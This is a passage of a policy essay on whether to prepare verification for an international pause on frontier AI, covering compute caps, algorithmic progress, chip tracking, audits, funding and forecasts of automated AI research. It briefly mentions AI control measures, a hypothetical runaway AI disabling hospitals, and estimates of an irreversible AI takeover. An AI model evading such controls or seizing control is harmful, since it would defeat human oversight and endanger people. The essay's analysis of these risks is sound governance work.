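A secret project also needs staff, any of whom might talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* ranks whistleblowers and intelligence work as probably the best ways to find one. It suggests copying an American scheme for reporting financial crime, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could interview researchers, with an official from each researcher's country present to prevent abuse.

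Nobody can say how well interviewing staff would work against a government that chose a small, loyal team and threatened their relatives. It would work better against a company, whose employees can resign and find another job. It would work much less well once AI systems could do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need only chips, rather than both chips and experts, and there may be hardly anyone left to interview.

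### How long the preparations would take

The published lead times differ widely between methods.

| Method | State in the literature | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower schemes, interviews, intelligence work | Governments already do all three | Little preparation |
| Locating the largest data centres | Mostly known already | Days or weeks |
| Registering chips and moving them to declared sites | Needs new laws and perhaps new buildings | 120 days allowed in MIRI's draft |
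| Monitoring equipment for data centres | Mostly undeveloped | 1–2 years, according to Alexander |
| Secure monitoring built into chips | Unsolved technical problems | 2–5 years, with weaker versions in months |
| Adding it to chips already in use | Depends on knowing where they are | A further 1–2 years |

MIRI's draft takes its estimate of 2–5 years from a 2024 study and says little had happened since to shorten it. The estimate of 1–2 years for existing chips is the MIRI team's own, more optimistic guess. Together, these estimates put remote monitoring of most chips three to seven years after serious work begins. A pause that began in 2027 would have to rely on inspectors, cameras, informants and switched-off machines.

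### Why a cap weakens

The faster algorithms improve, the faster a compute cap weakens. If they become *g* times as efficient every year, then after *t* years a training run at a cap of *C* operations achieves what would have taken *C* × *g*^*t* operations at the start. If *g* is 3, as MIRI's draft assumes from past trends, then after three years a cap of 10^24 FLOP permits what originally needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

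The real rate may be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier model's abilities with less training compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. At that median rate, after three years the same cap would permit abilities that originally needed 10^27. The paper used this method only as a rough check and calls it quite unreliable because there were so few examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) still gave a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study.

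The last column of the next table shows how long it would be until a training run at the 10^24 cap could match a 10^26 run done on the day the cap began. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs probably exceed 10^26.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | What the cap permits after 3 years, in starting FLOP | Years until it permits what 10^26 did |
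|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | An assumption for a world that limits research, used by Parshall | 3.4 × 10^24 | 11 |
| 2 times | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 8 × 10^24 | 7 |
| 3 times | MIRI's draft | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4 |
| 6 times | High end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 |
| 10 times | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10^27 | 2 |

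Progress is less smooth than this suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains it measured to the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A cap might therefore work well for several years and then become much less effective within a month.

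*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also found that the gains from algorithmic progress were much smaller for small training runs. An earlier estimate put the total improvement over a decade at 22,000 times, but for runs of about 10^16 FLOP it could be as little as 20 times. A cap might therefore keep developers from getting the full benefit of new ideas by stopping the largest runs. But 10^16 FLOP is a hundred million times smaller than MIRI's cap of 10^24, so it is hard to say how much of this would apply there.

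### Lowering the cap or limiting research

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency with the power to lower the compute cap as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the agency would have to cut a limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^22, and the number of H100s anyone could keep unsupervised from 16 to about 0.6. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues think might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable.

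MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train outside monitored facilities, and faster or more efficient AI chips. It would still allow research on AI for specific uses, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

Research is harder to police than large-scale training because it can need very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that developers needed fewer than 8 H100s to come up with about half of the new techniques in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would have trouble knowing which of its discoveries would work at scale. Inspectors could also check the training code at declared data centres for unfamiliar methods,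 to keep secret discoveries from reaching the largest machines.

The number of people who can advance the frontier is also small, probably in the thousands or tens of thousands. Most would obey the law, and investors would leave. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but describes this as speculative.

These restrictions would have serious drawbacks. Governments would tell scientists what they may study and publish, as they do with nuclear weapons design, and might have inspectors read researchers' code or monitor their work computers. A government could use the same powers against its critics or against research it disliked for other reasons. Badly written rules could also block harmless work. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% may well think these drawbacks are worse than the danger, and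 even someone who puts it at 20% might want the restrictions to expire unless governments renewed them.

### Computing power spent after training

A training cap also does not limit the computing power used to run a model. Developers can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, so companies could keep improving their systems without starting a new training run.

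More seriously, a model that can do AI research could help design its successor during the pause. When MIRI's draft appeared in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code, so a treaty drafted now would need stronger rules on running models.

Inspectors could use software to scan what users ask the models and what the models produce for forbidden research, or they could allow chips to run only approved models. AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to make weapons, so they could easily add AI research to the list. Proving to a foreign inspector that the scan covered everything would be much harder. A treaty body's software would also be reading the private conversations of more than a billion people, and voters might dislike that more than the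 cap itself.

The longer governments wait to pause, the more of this monitoring they would need, because a model that can continue the research on its own takes far fewer chips to run than to train.

### Compute overhang

A cap that ended after three years could leave the compute overhang that people feared in 2023. Companies would have kept buying chips to serve their existing models, and researchers would have kept collecting ideas, so three years of progress might arrive within a few months.

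The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If the supply of chips kept growing at that rate during a three-year pause and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the first run after the pause would have 5^3 × 3^3, or 3,375, times the effective compute of the last run before it. After a six-month pause, it would have about 4 times as much.

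But without the pause, developers would have reached the same point by the same date, so in this example the overhang makes progress more abrupt but no earlier. The abruptness is harmful because developers and regulators would have less chance to notice trouble in one generation of models before the next arrived. Whether that cancels the pause's benefit depends on how people used the three years. If they learned to align and test AI systems, they might handle a sudden jump better than they would have handled gradual progress without that knowledge. If they did nothing useful, they would have given up three years of AI's benefits and made the next stage more dangerous.

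The figure of 3,375 is also probably much too high. Companies bought chips at that rate partly because they were competing to train larger models, and a cap would remove that reason. Parshall uses another researcher's assumptions for a regime like MIRI's, in which algorithms improve by 50% a year, the computing power a dollar buys rises by 6%, and spending grows by 3%. Multiplied together, these rates give an increase of about 4.4 times over three years. This is one set of guesses, and it assumes that governments restrict research and chip design as well as training.

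Governments could reduce the overhang further by limiting chip production or by raising the cap in small steps, as Plan A does with its shared ceiling. MIRI's draft would let the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, though this would leave fewer chips for everything else people use AI for. Neither measure would help much if one country suddenly withdrew, because it would keep its chips. Destroying the data centres if an agreement collapses, as Kokotajlo proposes, would remove the overhang in that case, but it would also give every government a reason to keep some chips elsewhere.

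### How long a cap could hold

Nobody knows how capable a model has to be to become catastrophically dangerous, so any answer has to assume a threshold. Suppose the threshold is the capability that a 10^26 FLOP training run could reach on the day the pause started. Suppose also that both governments join, inspectors find all the large data centres, and the cap stays at 10^24 FLOP.

If research continued at its historical pace, the cap would hold for about four years, or only two if the highest estimate in the table is right. If limits on research reduced the yearly gain to 50%, it would hold for about 11 years, although one more discovery as important as the transformer would shorten that by nearly five years. If the danger began at 10^25 instead, these periods would be half as long. A cap of 10^27 would fail immediately at either danger level, because it would permit runs above both.

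All these figures are based on rates of progress that human researchers achieved, or might achieve under restrictions. If AI systems were already doing most of the research when the pause began, and inspectors couldn't control how people ran them, even two years might be optimistic. A pause of a few years is technically possible if it starts before then, though checking it would be intrusive and would miss some small violations. A cap lasting decades, which MIRI thinks may be necessary, would require governments to restrict research for just as long.

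## Which strategies the assumption rules out

A planner who assumes there will be no pause should drop work that pays off only if one happens, and cut back on work that needs more years than an unpaused race is likely to leave. Most AI safety work fits neither description. In the table, "model weights" are the numerical settings that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

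| Strategy | What the planner should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting pause treaties | Drop | A treaty that nobody signs prevents nothing |
| Designing international compute caps | Drop | A cap needs the same agreement as a treaty |
| Campaigning for a halt | Drop, unless it helps to win something smaller | Governments won't grant the main demand |
| Slow theoretical research on alignment | Cut back, unless AI can speed it up | Results may come too late |
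| Safety methods that companies can use while competing | Expand | A company can adopt them without waiting for its rivals |
| Security of model weights | Expand | Theft hands dangerous models to more people |
| Resilience to misuse | Expand | It limits the damage whoever builds the AI |
| Domestic law | Expand | It needs only one government |
| Deterrence between states | Expand | It needs no signed agreement |
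| Racing for a national lead | Expand, if the planner trusts the leader | If nobody stops, it matters more who is ahead |
| Chip tracking | Keep | It enforces export controls now and could enforce a cap later |
| Independent evaluators | Keep | They check companies now and could check states later |
| Incident reporting | Keep | It prevents repeat accidents and could trigger a pause |
| Exchanges between US and Chinese scientists | Keep | They reduce accidents and prepare for verification |

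### Treaties, campaigns and slow theory

The assumption most clearly rules out drafting treaties and designing caps, though parts of that work could still be used in another form. For example, MIRI's rules for registering chips could go into an American law.

It is less clear whether the assumption rules out campaigning for a halt. PauseAI argues that a civic movement would make AI governance efforts in general more likely to succeed, and calls this approach "badly neglected". In the discussion under the Effective Altruism Forum post *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, the head of PauseAI US likewise argues that such campaigning helps many safety measures short of a pause. If that is right, a planner certain that no pause will come could still fund protests, but would judge them by whether they helped to pass a testing law, and would probably prefer the protesters to ask for that law instead.

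Theoretical research on alignment looks for general reasons to expect an AI system to behave well, ideally something close to a proof. Suppose, with invented figures, that a research programme needs six years of human work and AI systems start to automate research in three. Without a pause, the programme will be half finished when it is needed. If AI then makes the theorists ten times as fast, they will finish in under four months. If it makes them only twice as fast, they will need another year and a half, and capabilities research will be speeding up too.

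Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, is betting on the faster case. It wants AI systems to do much of the work, with proofs and experiments as two separate checks for false progress. Its founders say they aren't confident this will work in time. Models can already run experiments and do serious mathematics, but they are worse than the best researchers at judging which theorems are worth proving. Whether a planner should cut back on theory therefore depends on forecasts about both automation and politics.

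### Methods that work during a race

A safety method gains value under the assumption if a single company or government can adopt it with little added expense or delay. A developer facing competition might keep a monitoring system that adds 2% to its computing bill, but it probably wouldn't keep a training method that doubles the time to build each model. Much of the work on AI control meets this condition. Control means restricting and watching an AI system closely enough that it can do little harm even if its goals are bad.

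In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI study, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that the United States may not need international cooperation to control frontier AI development, at least in the short term. It could regulate its own companies instead, provided it keeps its lead through export controls and protects its model weights very well.

This is probably the best argument that the strategies a no-pause planner favours together form a plan, but neither condition is secure. Amodei estimates a six- to twelve-month lead over China, so the "short term" would be very brief, and no company could yet meet RAND's highest standard for protecting weights.

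Securing model weights would also help with a pause. Barnett and Scher point out that as powerful AI spreads, more people can do frontier work, so any halt has to include more of them. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside one data centre, so that inspectors can monitor every copy by watching that building. Resilience to misuse would also help, since better defences against engineered diseases would help against a secret project that broke a treaty. But stronger security weakens deterrence, which relies on sabotage.

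### Work that serves both worlds

Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions and, for the most important ones, mark which of their four courses of action each would help. Nearly every question they mark as helpful for a halt would also help at least one other course. An emergency plan for AI accidents would help all four. They even mark the design of an Off Switch as useful to a US national project, presumably because a government trying to control AI worldwide would need a way to shut down AI that others run.

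The no-pause assumption matters even though much of the work is the same with or without a pause. People design a tool for the use they expect, so a version built for a world without a pause may be the wrong one for a treaty.

**Chip tracking.** American officials who enforce export controls want to know whether chips sold to an approved buyer are still where the buyer said they would be. A cap would require inspectors to know about every large group of chips, including those in the United States and those made in China. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make the inspectors' job easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to cooperate.

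A treaty also needs stronger chip security than export controls do. A chip that reports its location to a trusted server proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it, and anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Export controls might only need a key that smugglers can't extract, but a treaty needs one that would survive months of attack in a government laboratory. It also needs servers that both countries trust, because China is unlikely to install chips that report to an American agency.

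People who reject a pause can support chip tracking. Mowshowitz lists a Chip Security bill among three chip measures that Amodei wants Congress to pass. But a tracking system designed only to catch smugglers may need replacing before it could support a treaty.

For its 2025 review of a pilot risk report by Anthropic, the independent evaluator METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. This access is reasonable for checking a company that has invited the review, but it would not satisfy a government that suspected a rival of cheating.

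*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a few weeks of testing through a company's ordinary software interface, and the highest is what the paper calls "treaty-grade" confirmation. It recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies and says the fourth may eventually be needed to verify cooperation between the United States and China.

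| | Checking one company (level 2) | Checking a treaty (level 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Working assumption | The company isn't actively deceiving the auditors | The other side has large resources and will cheat if it can |
| Access | Internal documents, staff interviews, samples of training logs, records of computing use | Tamper-evident logs across all systems, model weights, training data, short-notice visits |
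| Typical methods | Repeating some of the company's own tests; comparing its policies with its practice | Taking sample chips apart to look for tampering; rewards for whistleblowers; several separate audit teams |
| What it can miss | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Entirely new ways of cheating |
| Rough cost | $1 million or more for several months | Several million dollars a year |
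| Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly late 2027, with large investments soon |

A pause inspector would mainly be looking for undisclosed training runs, and a level 2 audit can miss them. Evaluators could therefore do everything Amodei wants and still be of little use for a treaty. At level 3, auditors with years of continuous access and good records of computing use should be able to detect large hidden runs, but Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on the auditors' findings when the stakes were very high.

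The people doing this work would also have to change. Treaty inspectors in San Francisco would include Chinese officials, and Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see. Evaluators who know more secrets are also more attractive targets for spies. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

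A planner who wanted to preserve the option of a treaty could ask companies to start keeping tamper-evident records of their computing now. Level 2 auditors wouldn't need these records, but later inspectors could use them to check how a company had used its chips over the preceding years. The records could also be worth keeping without a treaty, because Brundage and colleagues think level 4 may become necessary for domestic regulation if AI grows dangerous enough.

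A regulator that receives an incident report from a company in its own country can demand the logs, ask what went wrong and order a fix. In July 2026, METR set out the questions an outside investigation of a misbehaving AI system should answer and the access investigators might need.

A government that reports an accident to a rival has to reveal enough to show that the incident wasn't an attack, without revealing how its best models work. It may have to do so within hours, long before any investigation is complete.

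Common categories for classifying incidents are valuable from the start if a pause is possible, because governments with incompatible records would have to argue about what had happened before they could agree on when to pause. Two governments that had recorded the same kinds of failure in the same way for three years could see whether failures were becoming more serious, and might be able to agree on how serious they would have to become before both paused. If a pause is impossible, each country can classify incidents however it likes, as long as urgent warnings get through.

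**Scientific exchanges.** In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's underground test sites to find out whether their instruments could check a limit on the size of tests. The two governments had signed a treaty setting that limit in 1974, but neither ratified it until 1990. The scientists didn't create the political will to ratify it, but their measurements made it easier for the two sides to agree on how to check the limit.

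American and Chinese scientists could do something similar with AI. Inspectors would need data centres that both sides trust in order to rerun declared work, and Scher and Thiergart list these among the things that engineers must start on early. The scientists could build a small one and try it on harmless models. A planner who had ruled out a pause would have little reason to pay for this and would limit the scientists' exchanges to preventing accidents and misuse.

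American officials might object that talks on model safety would also help China build better models. That is a fair worry about sharing training methods, but much less of one about jointly trying to break a tamper-proof seal, so verification may be one of the safer subjects to discuss.

### Strategies that make a later pause harder

Some strategies that seem sensible if nobody will stop also make it harder to stop later. The most obvious is racing for a national lead. If the Chinese government believed the United States was pursuing the national project Barnett and Scher warn against, it would have good reason to speed up its own AI development and hide it. It would also have trouble believing a later American offer to stop together.

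A company's lead can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Amodei thinks Anthropic's effort to raise the industry's standards works best from the front, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also says the effort works to some extent when a company isn't leading. Mowshowitz uses that admission to argue that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, setting one is a weaker reason to compete at the frontier, where Anthropic pushes everyone else to go faster.

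Defenders of racing reply that a leading company can give up some of its lead to be more cautious, an option a company in third place doesn't have. Greenblatt's Plan C depends on this. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a small, real example. By Amodei's estimate, the delay used up between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over China. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its American rivals, the delay used up nearly half of that lead.

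A lead gives a company some time for caution, but a company under pressure will probably be less cautious than it thinks necessary. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research, for example, is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. A government might be more cautious because it faces fewer rivals, though it may also be more afraid of losing.

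A lead could also help in negotiations. In *AI 2040*, China accepts a deal partly because it is behind. A lead helps in this way only if the leader stops while it still has something to offer and the other side trusts it to keep its word.

Dependence on AI revenue is a slower problem. Karpf argues that new technologies develop towards whatever makes money, and describes AI companies as racing for market share and investors' cash. The kind of pause MIRI proposes would let them keep selling their existing models, so their current income might last for a while. But investors are also paying for the growth they expect from better models, and much of that growth would disappear. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, more people stand to lose money from a pause and so have a reason to oppose one.

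The usual defence is that revenue pays for safety research and gives careful companies some influence. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. Shareholders tolerated a six-week delay, but nobody knows how they would react to a two-year one.

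Even funding for AI safety work can depend on the AI industry. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the field's donors, estimates that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a pause that reduced the company's value would also reduce what the foundation could give. Charities that rely on its money might hesitate to campaign for a pause, though this doesn't show that the foundation itself would oppose one.

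### How funders divide their money

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of AI safety spending by strategy, but the totals have grown very quickly. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The *Funder Bulletin*'s 2026 estimates for all the donors it covers add up to about $1.8 billion, but some of that money is counted twice.

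The largest grants went to research. Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which works on AI control, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. PauseAI US, by contrast, had three employees and a projected annual budget of $440,000. Its head complains in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that Open Philanthropy refused in 2023 to explore a pause as a policy.

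But PauseAI US is a poor measure of all pause advocacy. The Future of Life Institute, MIRI and ControlAI also campaign for limits, and this comparison leaves out what they spend. Jaan Tallinn's fund, which expected to give about $30 million in 2026, lists speed limits and off-switches among its priorities. Coefficient Giving also invited work on international coordination in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year.

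Older data don't answer the question either way. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which collects individual grants and events since 2005, counts $18.4 million for governance and $24.6 million for technical safety in 2023. But "governance" can include both a treaty and a domestic testing law, which belong at opposite ends of the table above. The collection also includes only what its compiler could find. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) calls policy and advocacy much more neglected than technical research, but its author wants a global ban on superintelligence and was explaining a choice of charities.

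All but one of the big grants are what one would expect from funders who had ruled out a pause. The exception, which is also the largest, went to an organisation that emphasises theory. Funders who expect no pause should cut back on theory unless automation can speed it up. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs, so the funder is paying for automation as well as theorists.

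Funders may also have chosen research for reasons unrelated to a pause. A laboratory can spend tens of millions of dollars on computing power and salaries, while an organisation with three employees could not quickly put that much to good use. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is its own staff's time, which favours a few large grants over many small ones.

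## What the assumption costs if a pause later becomes possible

A planner who rules out a pause saves the money and staff that verification and treaty work would have used. This choice does harm only if a pause later becomes politically possible. Suppose that in 2028 a runaway AI system disables hospitals in several countries, everyone can see that nobody intended it, and the US and Chinese governments each announce that they will stop if the other does. Their officials would then need an agreement they can sign and a way to verify compliance.

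### What officials would lack

The first problem for people who had planned on no pause would be a shortage of time. Monitoring equipment needs one to two years of work, according to Astral Codex Ten, and political alarm can fade much faster than that, as it seemed to in the Senate after the Hugging Face attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that a window for a pause has an 8% chance of closing in any month, so that it lasts about a year on average. Engineers who start work when it opens and need 18 months will finish in time with a probability of 0.92^18, or about 22%. If they have already built and tested the equipment and need only four months to install it, the probability is 0.92^4, or about 72%.

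Governments could do some things sooner. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could begin counting chips and setting up cameras as soon as a country let them into its data centres. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could make American companies slow down with essentially no further preparation. So a pause would still be possible without preparation, but it would probably be crude.

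The same proposal describes four kinds of domestic rule. The simplest lets companies use their computing power only to serve customers. A government could impose that very quickly, but it would stop safety experiments as well as training. Another rule reserves perhaps 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, and it needs auditors with deep access to check the split. A third bars companies from using any model for AI research until nine months after the model finished training. Under the most refined rule, outside assessors estimate the risk each company is running and the government caps it. That needs competent assessors who can withstand pressure from the companies, and training them would take more than a month.

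The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, similarly argues that governments wanting a reliable international agreement today would probably have to use mass inspections or shut down data centres. It warns that without better verification technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. People who want only a modest slowdown therefore have as much reason to prepare as people who want a halt, and perhaps more, because a halt is easier to check.

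Officials could at least start from the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but neither government has negotiated any of it. They would have to decide within weeks who can veto an inspection, what ends the pause and what happens to a company that breaks the rules. A clause they left vague could wreck the agreement months later.

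Few people know how to do this work. By some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification, according to IFP. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people attended the first workshop on verifying AI treaties, and appeals for arms-control veterans, diplomats and people who know the Chinese AI industry. Arms control has been shrinking too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox introduce, Daniel Kokotajlo says he expects a serious slowdown to need hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, much as American and Soviet staffs coordinated during the Second World War without trusting each other.

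Haste would also make trust harder to build. IFP concedes that foreign governments may have less confidence in verification equipment that the US government helped to develop. Ideally, several governments would develop the equipment together, or at least observe the work, but IFP thinks the need is now so urgent that speed probably matters more. An earlier start would have reduced the need to choose between speed and trust.

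The United States did prepare for the test ban. It began Project Vela, its programme for detecting nuclear explosions, in 1959, and launched the first Vela satellites a week after the Partial Test Ban Treaty came into force in October 1963. If it had waited for a treaty before funding the research, it would have known much less about what the Soviet Union was doing in the first years of the ban.

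### When AI might automate AI research

The sooner AI takes over AI research, the less anyone can prepare for a pause, because negotiation and inspection would both become much harder after that.

Forecasts of that date changed a lot during 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. That was a reason to expect automation later than in the scenario. But in the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for a narrower milestone, the full automation of a company's software engineering, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's forecasts hadn't changed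 much.

Less than three months later, the forecasts changed drastically. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given only even odds of this before 2029.

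The main cause was a report on Anthropic by METR. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. On the index it used, which combines many test scores, Anthropic's internal models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

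This estimate is weak in several ways. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how hard the tests are assumed to be. METR called the 80% a guess, and the public version of its report leaves out the evidence that growth in computing power can't explain the change. Lifland and colleagues admit that in August even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, and that they haven't established why the model was wrong.

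IFP cites slower forecasts. METR's own simple model predicts that over 99% of AI research tasks will be automated in 2032, and Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Epoch's finding doesn't contradict METR's later one, because METR had access to unreleased Anthropic models.

If engineers began serious work on monitoring equipment in January 2027 and needed one to two years, the equipment would be ready between January 2028 and January 2029.

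| Forecast | When AI automates AI research | Would the equipment be ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, model adjusted to fit METR's estimate | Median of February 2027 | No |
| Lifland and colleagues, recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 | No |
| Lifland and colleagues, trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 | Only if the work went quickly |
| Kokotajlo in August 2026 | Even odds before 2029 | Perhaps |
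| METR's simple model, in IFP | Over 99% of tasks by 2032 | Yes |

The last row uses a slightly different milestone from the others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, gives an even looser estimate that governments could verify rules on data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort.

If the November forecast is right, the best equipment will come too late. That supports planning without a pause but doesn't settle the matter, because officials could still draft a text, train inspectors and register chips in a few months. Lifland and colleagues want the companies to pause first and governments to reach an international agreement afterwards, so that verification can be built during the pause. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before inviting China to match it, partly because Chinese developers depend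 heavily on American progress and would slow down too.

A planner also doesn't know which row of the table is right. If they give equal weight to 2027 and 2030, about half of any chance of a pause would come too soon for new equipment to help. They would then need to decide whether the other half is worth preparing for.

### When preparation pays

A simple model can answer that question. Let *p* be the chance that a political window opens in time for the preparation to be useful. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a pause works if people have prepared, and *q*₀ the chance that it works if they haven't. *V* is how much a working pause would cut the risk of catastrophe, and *C* is how much the same people and money would cut it if they did something else. Preparation pays if

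*p* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *V* > *C*.

If *p* = 5%, *q*₁ = 0.5, *q*₀ = 0.1 and *V* = 10 percentage points, the gain from preparation is 0.05 × 0.4 × 10, or 0.2 percentage points. These numbers are illustrative, although the values of *q* are roughly what the closing-window example would suggest after allowing for other problems. If the same effort would remove 0.05 percentage points of risk elsewhere, preparation removes four times as much. With the other numbers unchanged, preparation removes more risk than the alternative whenever *p* is above 1.25%.

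The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Quantity | Starting value | Preparation stops paying when it is |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance of a window | 5% | Below 1.25% |
| *q*₁, chance a prepared pause works | 0.5 | Below 0.2 |
| *q*₀, chance an unprepared pause works | 0.1 | Above 0.4 |
| *V*, risk a working pause removes | 10 points | Below 2.5 points |
| *C*, risk removed by other work | 0.05 points | Above 0.2 points |

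This result is sensitive to errors in the estimates because they multiply. It would not be surprising if any one of *p*, *V* and the improvement from preparation were half as large as assumed. If all three are, the gain falls to 0.025 points and the effort would be better used elsewhere.

The 5% is the bottom of the range that the *AI 2040* team gave for its own plan, so a sceptic may well want a lower figure. Estimates of *V* vary even more between people. In one example, the AI Futures Project supposes that racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that good American regulation could cut this to about 40%. *V* would then be about 35 percentage points, and preparation would be worthwhile at any *p* above about 0.36%.

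For someone who thinks AI has only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, *V* can't be above 1 point. With *C* at 0.05, *p* would have to be at least 12.5% to justify preparing. But if the danger is small, other safety work also removes less of it. If *V* and *C* are both divided by ten, the threshold goes back to 1.25%. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore agree about whether to prepare, as long as they roughly agree on what share of the danger a pause would remove and what share the alternatives would. The pessimists at MIRI, who think little besides a halt would help, have a high *V* and a low *C*, so for them even a very small *p* is enough.

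*C* is the easiest number to relate to a budget. IFP estimates that a good cluster of chips for building and attacking verification prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. If the whole preparatory programme cost $50 million, and other safety work removed one percentage point of risk per billion dollars, *C* would be 0.05 percentage points.

Installing the equipment everywhere would cost much more. Kokotajlo puts the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, according to Rodriguez and Cox. At $2 billion, *C* would be 2 points, and installation would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 50%. So under the model, when *p* is low, it is better to design, test and draft now, and to leave the expensive installation until a window looks likely. Prototypes alone would raise *q*₁ by less than a finished system would, but even if they raised it to only 0.3, the gain would be 0.1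 points, twice the cost.

Some of this has begun. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia chips to rerun samples of declared work, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. IFP proposes going further with a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about how they will use small clusters, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching cheaters. The contest would also show whether 0.5 is a sensible value for *q*₁, which nobody can now say with much confidence.

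If preparation is useful whether or not a pause becomes possible, that benefit reduces *C*. IFP limits itself to measures that would be cheap or beneficial even if automated research never became dangerous, such as technology that lets companies prove they haven't trained a model on hazardous virology data. If the benefit is large enough, the preparation is worthwhile even when *p* is zero.

### How the assumption fulfils itself

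Preparation might also raise *p*, because officials are more likely to consider a pause if somebody can show them how it would work. Suppose preparation raises *p* to 7%, instead of leaving it at 5% as assumed so far. Without preparation, a pause removes 0.05 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.05 points of risk on average. With preparation, it removes 0.07 × 0.5 × 10, or 0.35 points. The gain from preparing is then 0.3 points instead of 0.2.

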